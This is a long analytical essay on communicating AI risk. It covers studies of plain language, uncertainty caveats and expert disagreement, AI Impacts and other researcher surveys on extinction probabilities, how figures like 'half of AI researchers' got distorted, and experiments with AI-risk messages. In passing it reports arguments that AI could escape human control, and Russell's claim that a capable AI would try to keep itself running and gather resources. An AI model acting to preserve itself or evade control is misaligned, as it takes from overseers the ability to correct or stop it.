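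Popular articles may also make bolder claims than technical ones, so ease of reading alone may not explain the result. To address this, in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) wrote two versions of each text, one with technical terms and one with everyday words in their place. Their 43 participants were students who strongly believed that humans cause climate change. Each student read two texts that attributed climate change to humans and two that attributed it to natural causes, such as changes in the sun.

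| Average answer (1 to 7) | Blames humans, easy | Blames humans, difficult | Blames nature, easy | Blames nature, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Finds the author credible | 5.40 | 3.95 | 3.26 | 3.02 |
| Trusts own judgement | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wants to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

Easy wording made a clear difference only when the text supported what students already believed. None of the differences between the last two columns is statistically significant. If the pattern holds for AI, a plain account of how a system could escape human control would mainly make people who already fear this more sure of themselves. Restoring the caveats might not prevent this, because the easy and difficult texts in this experiment differed in their jargon, not their caveats.

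Later studies have used plain-language summaries, which are non-technical accounts that some journals publish beside the usual abstract. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (*A new dimension of simplified science communication*, 2025) turned the summaries and abstracts of four psychology papers into two-minute cartoons and showed 179 students either the summary versions or the abstract versions. Those who saw the summary versions found the research more credible (5.16 against 4.56 out of seven) and felt better able to evaluate it (3.52 against 3.11), but they were not significantly more ready to make a decision without more information. Their confidence in evaluating the research was still below the middle of the scale, so "overconfident" may be too strong a word.

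Some extra confidence is also justified. In an experiment with 166 people, *Straight From the Scientist's Mouth* found that readers of plain-language summaries understood the findings more accurately than readers of abstracts. A rise in confidence is a problem only if it is larger than the rise in understanding, which a study can't establish by measuring confidence alone. Scharrer and colleagues would reply that understanding a text does not equip anyone to judge whether it is true. Their point is fair on subjects where experts agree, but a reader who defers to one AI expert may get an answer that another rejects.

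Warning people about the effect does not seem to help much. Salzmann and colleagues showed some students a four-and-a-half-minute video about the effect beforehand, but the video changed nothing. In earlier experiments they review, telling readers that a topic was controversial or complex weakened the effect but did not remove it.

### The illusion of understanding

People often overestimate how well they can explain how something works, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) found that after people tried to explain in detail how political policies would work, they felt they understood the policies less well and their opinions became more moderate. Listing reasons for their opinions did not have this effect.

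The first half of that finding has held up better than the second. In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three close replications with about 1,050 participants in total. People again rated their understanding lower after trying to explain a policy, but they did not become more moderate. FORRT, a project that records replications, classes this attempt as a failure, along with a 2023 study in which people who explained a policy held more extreme positions. Someone who wants a ban on superintelligence might therefore find they can't say how governments would enforce it, and still want it just as much.

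People can also feel that they understand something because somebody else does. In an experiment reported in *You Understand, So I Understand*, participants rated their own understanding of scientific information at 3.11 on average when they heard that scientists understood it, and at 2.70 when they heard that scientists did not. A statement with hundreds of expert signatures could have a similar effect, even if it explains nothing. Likewise, telling readers that developers do not fully understand their own systems should make readers less sure of their own understanding, though these studies did not test that.

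### A range costs less trust than a vague warning

Van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments with 5,780 people to test what happens when a writer admits that a figure is uncertain. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. The unemployment text gave an official estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. One group saw only that number, another also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

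The researchers then pooled the comparable results from their four online experiments. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who read nothing about uncertainty.

| Outcome | Range added | Verbal statement added |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

When given the range, people relied on the number slightly less and trusted its source about as much as before, which is what a caveat should achieve. The verbal statement reduced trust more, perhaps because it set no limit on how wrong the number could be. But this explanation doesn't fit all the findings, because halving or doubling the range made little difference to trust, and neither did changing the words to "slightly" or "a lot" higher or lower. Van der Bles and colleagues suspect that readers did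 not know what counts as a wide range for unemployment, so the range needed explaining, like any other number.

In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment on the BBC News website answered questions in October 2019. Those who read that the rate was "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure less certain than those who read "3.9%", but trusted it and the statisticians behind it just as much. Adding only the word "estimated" had no detectable effect, and in the online experiments most people did not take it as a sign of uncertainty. Adding "estimated" to a forecast about AI would therefore probably not tell most readers that the forecast is uncertain.

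Averages like these can hide opposite reactions. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* (2025), Dries, McDowell and colleagues asked 601 Americans about vaccine safety and another 1,001 about extreme weather, then gave them evidence that either matched or contradicted their beliefs. They also told some participants that the evidence was uncertain and why. This made people who doubted the evidence trust it more and people who agreed with it trust it less.

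In the weather experiment, the link between belief and trust almost disappeared. Without the caveat, each standard deviation of better fit between people's beliefs and the evidence went with 0.50 standard deviations more trust in the text. With the caveat, the figure was

0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10.

Van der Bles and colleagues earlier found no such pattern when they compared people with different views on immigration. Dries and colleagues suggest that the texts in that study were not controversial enough for the pattern to appear. If they are right, a campaign that tests a hedged warning about AI only on its own supporters will conclude that hedging reduces trust and miss that it could win over sceptics.

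### Honest messages can persuade fewer people

Michael Bang Petersen and his colleagues tested how more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans, responded to openness about the drawbacks of COVID-19 vaccines. They found that openness "decreases acceptance but increases trust", according to the title of their 2021 paper, which is cited in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

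Openness does not always involve this trade-off. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages with balanced ones that included risks, benefits and uncertainties. According to The Communication Initiative, 2,928 British adults took part in the vaccine experiment. The balanced message did not reduce trust, and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that people with neutral or negative opinions of the vaccine found that message slightly more trustworthy. This agrees with what Dries and colleagues found among doubters, although the balanced message differed from the persuasive one in several ways.

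Leaving out uncertainty can also reduce trust later, if the facts turn out differently. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment from November 2020, before most people knew how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked. They asked 328 British adults to imagine a government announcement. Half heard that a vaccine was 60% effective, and half that it was between 50% and 70% effective because the data did not allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then read that the best research put the figure nearer 40%.

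Both groups had trusted the speaker equally at first, so admitting uncertainty had not reduced trust. After the bad news, people who had heard the confident version lost more trust and more of their intention to get vaccinated, by 0.34 standard deviations in each case. Candour may not explain the whole difference, because the cautious speaker was also less wrong. The true figure was 20 points below the confident estimate but only 10 points below the bottom of the cautious speaker's range. Still, the experiment comes closer to testing the cry-wolf argument than the studies of climate deadlines do.

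*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 vaccine-hesitant people, of whom 265 said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265, about 61% complained of missing information, including uncertainties and harms, but about 91% complained that the messages were incomprehensible. People are not always right about why they hold an opinion, but these answers don't support adding caveats in a way that makes the text harder to read.

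### Caveats in science news

Acknowledging a study's limitations can make a scientist seem more trustworthy. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe an experiment in which college students read news articles about cancer research, for example on whether lycopene, a substance in tomatoes, prevents prostate cancer. When the scientist behind the study pointed out its limitations, students rated both the scientist and the journalist as more trustworthy, and the scientist as no less expert. When the experiment was repeated with people recruited in shopping malls, only the journalist was rated more trustworthy.

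The wording of a caveat matters. In a German study, a scientist who called an estimate of how common long COVID is "of limited significance" lost trust, possibly because such a strong caveat made readers wonder why anyone had reported the number. In another experiment, casual hedges such as "sort of" made a worse impression than "may" on people who scored low on a test of scientific reasoning. *Individual Uncertainty and the Uncertainty of Science* found that readers who noticed that a result was tentative tended to find the text less credible. This is only a correlation, and people who already distrusted a text may have looked harder for weaknesses.

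These experiments provide better evidence about trust than about attention, because the participants already had an article in front of them. Nobody measured how many people would have skipped a headline with "may" in it. The closest evidence is from Salzmann and colleagues, who found that students were no more likely to say they would like, share or comment on the plain cartoons than the technical ones (2.78 against 2.64 out of seven). But that study tested technical terms rather than caveats, and students who say they would share a video might not do it.

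### Uncertainty is different from disagreement

Suppose ten volcanologists all say the chance of an eruption this century is between 5% and 15%. They agree about how uncertain they are. If five of them instead say 1% and the other five say 19%, the average is still 10%, but they can't all be right. A reader told "about 10%" would hear the same message in both cases. In the second case, the reader also needs to know that the experts disagree and what they disagree about.

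Audiences usually react worse to disagreement among experts than to uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which people read about a possible link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. They found the source less credible when half the experts asserted the link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. Gretton and Mastroianni similarly report that conflicting messages about red meat and cancer lowered trust in scientists, more so when researchers or their findings contradicted each other than when a single source changed its advice.

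In one study of cancer news, however, people's trust in the medical profession rose when doubts about the reported research came from scientists who had not worked on it. People may have seen the outside criticism as a sign that scientists check each other's work.

When experts disagree, people can also choose which ones to believe. Dries and colleagues cite a study in which people read about a scientific dispute over vaccines. Afterwards, supporters of vaccines thought them more effective than before, and opponents thought them less so. Dries and colleagues saw no such polarisation in their own experiments, where the text described uncertain evidence without a dispute.

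Preparing readers for changes or uncertainty may reduce the loss of trust. Gretton and Mastroianni describe a study in which experts kept more of their credibility after COVID-19 advice changed if people had first read that change is normal and a sign of progress. Reassurance given at the same time as the bad news was less effective. In a Spanish experiment about an imaginary flu vaccine, people trusted the health ministry less when it admitted uncertainty, even when it added that nobody has perfect knowledge of health risks.

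### From unemployment figures to AI

*Paper Summary*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, condenses the work of van der Bles and colleagues into advice: "Numerically expressing uncertainty when talking to the public is fine." This advice leaves out that the experiments dealt with facts about the past and present, such as how many people were out of work. A probability of human extinction expresses uncertainty about the future, which van der Bles and colleagues treat as a separate subject. They note that people generally dislike this kind of uncertainty when they have to make decisions.

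The findings would carry over only if readers also tolerated much wider ranges. There is some evidence that they might. In one of the online experiments, people read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000, and the range did not significantly reduce their trust in the number. But every figure in that range was still a fall in unemployment. Readers could not tell from a range of 1% to 90% whether to expect an AI catastrophe, and they might reasonably conclude that the speaker does not know.

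Much of the uncertainty about AI also comes from disagreement, so the aluminium and red-meat experiments may be a better guide than the BBC website experiment. A speaker could lose less trust by presenting the dispute as a single range, but that would hide the fact that many experts are confident of opposite answers.

Readers would also have to trust AI speakers as much as they trust civil servants and cancer researchers. Gretton and Mastroianni describe an experiment on the side effects of an acne medicine, in which giving a range instead of a single figure generally made the speaker less credible. A fairly narrow range didn't reduce a local doctor's credibility, but it did reduce a drug company's. Many of the best-known speakers on AI risk run companies that build AI, so they are more like the drug company than the doctor.

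An admission is most convincing when it goes against the speaker's interest, which may be why cancer researchers gained trust by criticising their own studies. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence could gain trust in the same way by conceding that extinction is not certain. It is harder to predict how people would react to a chief executive who says that the company's product might kill everyone, because some may take it as a confession and others as a boast about the product's power.

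## What would an accurate short message say when experts disagree?

Specialists could agree on what the English bowel-cancer leaflet should say, but AI researchers give incompatible answers about the chance of a catastrophe. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Other researchers' answers are spread between these two. Researchers agree more about which problems deserve work than about the odds.

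### What researchers answer when asked for a probability

The largest collection of probabilities comes from AI Impacts. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 (about 15%) replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the peer-reviewed results in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

Each participant received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three began "What probability do you put on" and named the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause and the time period. The figures below come from the paper's 2024 version.

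| Cause and period in the question | People who answered | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances", no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| "Future AI advances", within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems", no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |

The means are two to three times the medians because some people gave very high answers. Both are correct summaries, but the median is the middle researcher's answer, while the mean is the estimate a reader would reach by trusting every respondent equally.

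The bottom row should not be higher than the top one, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's answers are inconsistent. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had found the same pattern and suggested that it might be chance, or that people find a specific story more believable than a general one. Chance became a weaker explanation when the pattern returned in a much larger survey.

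Question wording also changed researchers' forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task. When AI Impacts asked for the year in which the probability would reach 50%, the combined answer was 17 years away. When it gave researchers specific years and asked for the probabilities, the combined forecast reached 50% at 34 years.

The most extreme effect comes from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses. Participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents meant such tiny numbers, because researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give answers similar to or slightly higher than those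 of other researchers. This is a reasonable defence of the 5% figure, but the figure is still a summary of opinions rather than a measurement of the risk.

Who answers a survey matters as much as how the question is worded. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, gave a median of about 50% on nearly the same question before the talk. AI Impacts tried to avoid this kind of selection by not mentioning risk in its invitations and by paying participants. In its survey, researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%, so the result did not come from people already worried about the subject.

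The same check shows that some respondents gave their answers little thought. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, found that many skilled AI researchers have had limited exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the AI Impacts survey and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Respondents had to imagine one, so two people who both answered 5% may have imagined different things.

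These answers are also three years old. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but had not released the results when it wrote its *FAQ*. Anyone who quotes the 5% today should give the date of the survey.

### How 3% and 5% can both be right

In April 2026 Nature cited a finding that only about 3% of AI scientists named extinction as their top worry, which seems to contradict all this. The finding comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026). In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, which included the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote something, 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

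O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed responses from 4.3% of the people they emailed, so their sample is more exposed to selection bias than the AI Impacts one. But even a perfect sample could produce both results, because researchers can take one risk seriously and still name another as their biggest worry. If every AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% and regarded misinformation as a problem already under way, they might all name misinformation and none name extinction.

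The 3% therefore counts only the researchers who worried most about existential risk, and doesn't measure how worried researchers were about it overall. By the same method, only 4.5% were most worried about bias and 4.0% about privacy, but that doesn't mean the field is unconcerned about either. The 3% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. "Alignment and control" was a separate category with 4.0%, and "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" had another 4.6% between them. Together with existential risk, these categories cover at most 12% of researchers, since one answer could count in several, and some of those people surely had smaller harms in mind.

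The finding corrects the impression that AI researchers think about little except extinction. But it can't support the title *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*, which RAI UK, a British programme on responsible AI, gave to the survey team's own summary. The survey question was about people's greatest concern, and someone who named a different one could still be concerned about the existential threat.

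Researchers can be optimistic about AI and still be concerned about it. In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

### What became of "half of AI researchers"

A statistic that spread in 2023 was distorted in the opposite direction. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, built a popular talk around it. According to his website, half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance that "humans will go extinct from their inability to control AI". The physicist Max Tegmark wrote in Time that half of them "give AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction". The historian Yuval Noah Harari attributed the figure to "over 700 top academics" in the New York Times.

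Sundin's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* traces all three versions of the claim to the 2022 AI Impacts survey. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 people with papers at two machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. The claim rests on the question about human inability to control AI, which 162 of them answered. Half of those 162, or 81 people, gave a probability of 10% or more.

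People who repeated the claim left out most of the outcome described in the survey question. The question covered extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, so a respondent who expected people to survive under machine control could answer 50% without expecting anyone to die. AI Impacts warns that shortening this to "risk of extinction" can mislead, because some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Tegmark also left out the loss of control, which Harris had kept.

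They also chose the question with the highest median answer, 10%. The median was 5% among the 149 people who received the more general question about AI advances. A third question, intended for all respondents, was how likely various long-run outcomes would be if machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was also 5%.

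Sundin's correction also contains a mistake. He divides 162 by 4,271 and reports a response rate of 4%, which implies that nearly everyone refused to answer. But AI Impacts gave the question to only a random part of its sample, to test whether wording mattered, and the response rate was 17%. The actual drawback of having only 162 answers is a margin of error of about eight points either way on the "half".

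The figure was also less wrong than he suggests. Of the 559 people who answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, 48% gave a probability of at least 10%. In the larger 2023 survey, the share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording. A fair version, only a few words longer than Tegmark's, would be that about half of the AI researchers who replied saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

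Even that version gives only one side of the distribution, because a quarter of the respondents in 2022 put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 0%. A campaigner, a journalist and a sceptic could accurately summarise the same answers as "nearly half said 10% or more", "the median was 5%" or "a quarter said zero". The median can also be misread, and AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains that "median 5%" does not mean that 5% of researchers expect a catastrophe.

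### "More than 10% within the next decade"

A P(doom) figure is one person's answer to a question that has no agreed wording. The most widely read one of 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the company and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

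Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed Hubinger's words in full, Fortune (2026) quoted them almost identically, and CBS News (2026) reported the same speaker and figure. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), he called the risk from existing models "low" but worried that AI might soon improve itself. He did not explain how AI would kill everyone.

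This P(doom) figure is unusually clear because it specifies an outcome, a period and the person whose opinion it is. Many others leave out at least one of these. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026), which could describe outcomes well short of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, is usually cited with a figure of 10% to 20%. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) attaches a period of three decades to that figure, but many reports give none. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, instead quotes Hinton's personal estimate from 2024, "more than 50 percent". The two figures could be consistent if the lower one allows for the views of colleagues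 who disagree, but a headline rarely has room to explain that.

Hubinger's clear sentence still began to change within two days. The headline of Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, turned "more than 10%" into "10%". A small news site went further with *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026). That headline takes the number from Hubinger and the date from Coxon, who had given no number. The article's own summary attributes the estimate correctly, but only to people who read past the headline. The change of date matters. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would give a chance by the end of 2030, 4.3 years later, of

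1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4%.

The headline therefore more than doubles the danger for that period, unless most of the risk comes early.

A reader could also mistake Hubinger's opinion for the view of the field. The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 5% chance over a hundred years, and that figure included disempowerment. Hubinger gave a narrower outcome at least twice that chance in a tenth of the time. He may still be right, since the survey predates much of the progress that alarmed him, and people inside the companies see models that the public does not. But people who choose a career in AI safety are more likely than their colleagues to have been worried in the first place.

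Some critics would rather have no number at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has a track record of predicting such an event. Hinton also doubts such estimates and told CNN that anyone who gives one is "really just making a wild guess". According to Axios, 10% can be shorthand for deep uncertainty inside an AI company, but to outsiders it sounds like a Boeing executive announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

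The comparison with an aircraft is partly misleading, because an engineer's 10% would rest on test flights and past crashes, while the AI estimates are guesses. It is still fair in that passengers would want to know the head of safety was worried, even if the number were a guess. AI Impacts defends its surveys on similar grounds. People had often assumed that nobody who works in AI fears a catastrophe, and the responses show that some do. Governments also have to act on some view of the future, whether or not anyone states it.

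Removing the number does not make the message clearer. Two days after the resignation, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, who saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Christiano names the event more precisely than most people who offer a P(doom). But "meaningful" is as vague as "serious", and "very near term" could mean months or years. Someone who disagrees with Hubinger at least has a specific number to dispute.

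### What researchers do agree on

Experts come closest to a shared view on research priorities. In 2022, 69% of respondents thought society should give AI safety research more priority, up from 49% in 2016, and 11% wanted less. Grace and colleagues report broad agreement on this again in 2023. The 69% majority is larger than the share who gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more, so it must include people who consider extinction very unlikely.

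Experts' support for more safety research shows less agreement than it seems to. AI Impacts defined safety research broadly, as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so someone worried about ordinary software failures could favor more of it. AI Impacts also did not ask what society should give up in exchange.

In 2022, AI Impacts showed researchers an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He argues that an AI system's goals may not fully match human values, and that a capable system will try to keep itself running and gather resources because that helps with almost any task. Of those surveyed, 82% said the argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, and only 4% said the problem was not real. But 40% thought it less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in AI, while 27% thought it more valuable. A writer could accurately say that most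 of the researchers surveyed take the problem seriously, but not that most consider it urgent.

### Three messages and three probabilities

Suppose the bus driver who saw the poster has decided how likely catastrophe must be for him to support each of three policies. He would support paying for more research if the chance were above 0.01%, and compulsory outside testing of AI systems if it were above 1%. He would accept a ban on superintelligence only above 10%, because superintelligence might cure diseases. These thresholds are invented, and a person who gives great weight to future generations might set all of them far lower.

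| Policy and the driver's threshold | Chance is 0.1% | Chance is 5% | Chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| More research (0.01%) | Support | Support | Support |
| Compulsory testing (1%) | Oppose | Support | Support |
| Ban on superintelligence (10%) | Oppose | Oppose | Support |

"It could happen" is compatible with every column, so it can settle only the choice about research, which requires knowing only that the outcome is possible. Some experts may still reject the statement, since a quarter of the respondents in 2022 answered 0%, although some of them may have been rounding down. It also leaves out most of what researchers disagree about, because it doesn't distinguish an estimate of 0.1% from one of 50%.

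"Experts disagree, and many take it seriously" fits the surveys better. It would still be accurate if the median in a new survey were 2% or 15% instead of 5%, and it corrects readers who think that every expert is frightened or that none is. It also settles the question of research, but leaves the other two open. The driver will oppose compulsory testing if he sides with the researchers who said zero, and support it if he sides with those who said 10% or more.

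More detail would help him decide about testing, because the median and mean answers in the 2023 survey are both well above 1%. It would not settle the ban, because the median of 5% is below his threshold and the mean of 16.2% is above it. His decision depends on whether he goes by the middle researcher's answer or the average of all the answers, and he can't make that choice if the message gives only one figure.

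The message "It will happen if we build it" would settle all three policies, because it puts the chance at 100% if anyone builds superintelligence. Hardly any of the researchers surveyed believe this. In 2022, only 50 of the 559 people who answered the question about extremely bad outcomes put the chance at 50% or higher, even though they were asked to assume that machines would outperform people at every task.

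Those machines are not quite the superintelligence of the slogan, but another question in the survey helps to bridge the gap. The median respondent saw a 60% chance that machines would become "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of that point. Consider a researcher who gave both median answers. Even if every extremely bad outcome in that researcher's 5% came from such machines, the chance of one, given that they exist, would be at most

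5% ÷ 60% ≈ 8%.

A survey cannot show that Yudkowsky and Soares are wrong, since a minority of experts may understand a danger before the rest. Their sentence accurately reports what they believe, but it misleads readers who take it for what AI researchers believe.

The surveys would support a longer sentence: "In 2022, a quarter of AI researchers surveyed saw no chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction, nearly half saw at least a 10% chance, and most wanted more safety research." It is nearly twice as long as the 2023 statement and still omits the mechanism, the time period and the low response rate. The driver could use it to decide about research but not about a ban, though he would learn that researchers disagree about the probability he needs for that decision.

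## What do experiments with AI-risk messages show?

Since 2023, researchers have tested headlines, articles, arguments, stories and a public talk about AI on about 20,000 people. Warnings usually made people rate the dangers somewhat higher, and a few increased support for regulation. But none of the researchers tested whether people's beliefs became more accurate, so there is hardly any evidence from these experiments on whether the messages improved or distorted understanding.

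### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, as critics often argue. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, or to read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across topics.

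Participants then rated possible harms in up to three ways. For capability, they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm. For likelihood, they rated how likely the harm was in the next ten years, and for impact, how significant it would be if it happened. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
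|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Yes |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | Yes |
| Capability to cause existential harm | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | No |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | No |
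| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | No, narrowly |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | No |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they did not consistently make present harms seem smaller. The one sign of distraction, a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, did not reappear in the larger third experiment. These results are good evidence against a large distraction effect on individual readers, but they don't address the argument that institutions get distracted. A minister who worries equally about extinction and biased software still has limited time for AI, so working on one can leave less time for the other.

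The capability question also mixes two judgements, because a person can think AI capable of wiping out humanity and still think it very unlikely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added the separate questions, but their main results give the effect on likelihood only for immediate harms. The clearest finding is that extinction headlines make a catastrophe seem more possible. In fuzzy-trace theory's terms, some readers may have moved from "impossible" to "possible", which need not change a numerical estimate much.

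In every group, people rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones, but rated the two about equal in impact. The similar impact ratings are strange, since a catastrophe that killed everyone would also kill everyone who suffers from biased decisions. A ten-point scale may leave too little room to rate a catastrophe above other serious harms, or people may not have pictured what the statements described.

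The study's main results do not include worry, which is a separate outcome. Yet in the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes people as "much more worried about present risks". Hoes and Gilardi also asked about feelings towards AI, support for AI policies and a petition for responsible development, but the main results do not include those answers either.

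### From one sentence to eight pages

Longer messages have changed opinions more, although no experiment has varied length alone. In one study, some people read a sentence saying that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Afterwards, 55% of them supported developing AI, only three points below the 58% among people who read no such message. Among people who read a sentence about AI's benefits, 59% supported developing it.

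In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University tested whole articles on an American sample that matched the census on age, sex, education, region and race. Of the participants, 829 read 426 words on the benefits of AI, 877 read 405 words on its risks, and 1,330 read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80, and the benefits article raised them by 0.40. The risk article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21, while the benefits article did not reduce it.

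These effects may be slightly overestimated. The survey ended for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but people in the comparison group were not given an article. The article groups therefore lost their least patient members, which may explain some of the difference. The article on risks also covered surveillance, unfeeling robots and students who never learn to write, so we can learn little from it about how people respond to warnings of catastrophe.

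In an experiment on AI and the environment, a short text changed beliefs much more than policy preferences. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans a short text on how AI saves energy, a short text on how much energy it uses, or no text. On a scale from −100 to 100, the text on energy use made people's view of AI's environmental impact 29.4 points more negative but raised support for stricter environmental rules on AI companies by only 5.4 points.

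The positive text had a larger effect on one policy, raising support for subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest this was because the positive text was about energy use in buildings, which the subsidies address, while the negative text was about AI in general. If they are right, a warning about AI will raise support most for a policy that addresses the specific danger it describes. The 22-word *Statement on AI Risk* may then do little to raise support for any particular policy.

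*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that ran from January to May 2026, used the longest texts, in packets of seven or eight pages. It mainly tested the effect of human-like language. Some people read that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", and others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Among the 718 people who read one of the four main versions, the wording made little or no difference to views on jobs, responsibility for harm, loss of control or the effectiveness of safety testing.

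That is mildly reassuring for anyone who explains AI in everyday words. But Hou and colleagues asked readers for their opinions about AI, not whether they now believed that the systems literally think. Human-like language could cause that misunderstanding without changing anyone's opinion about jobs.

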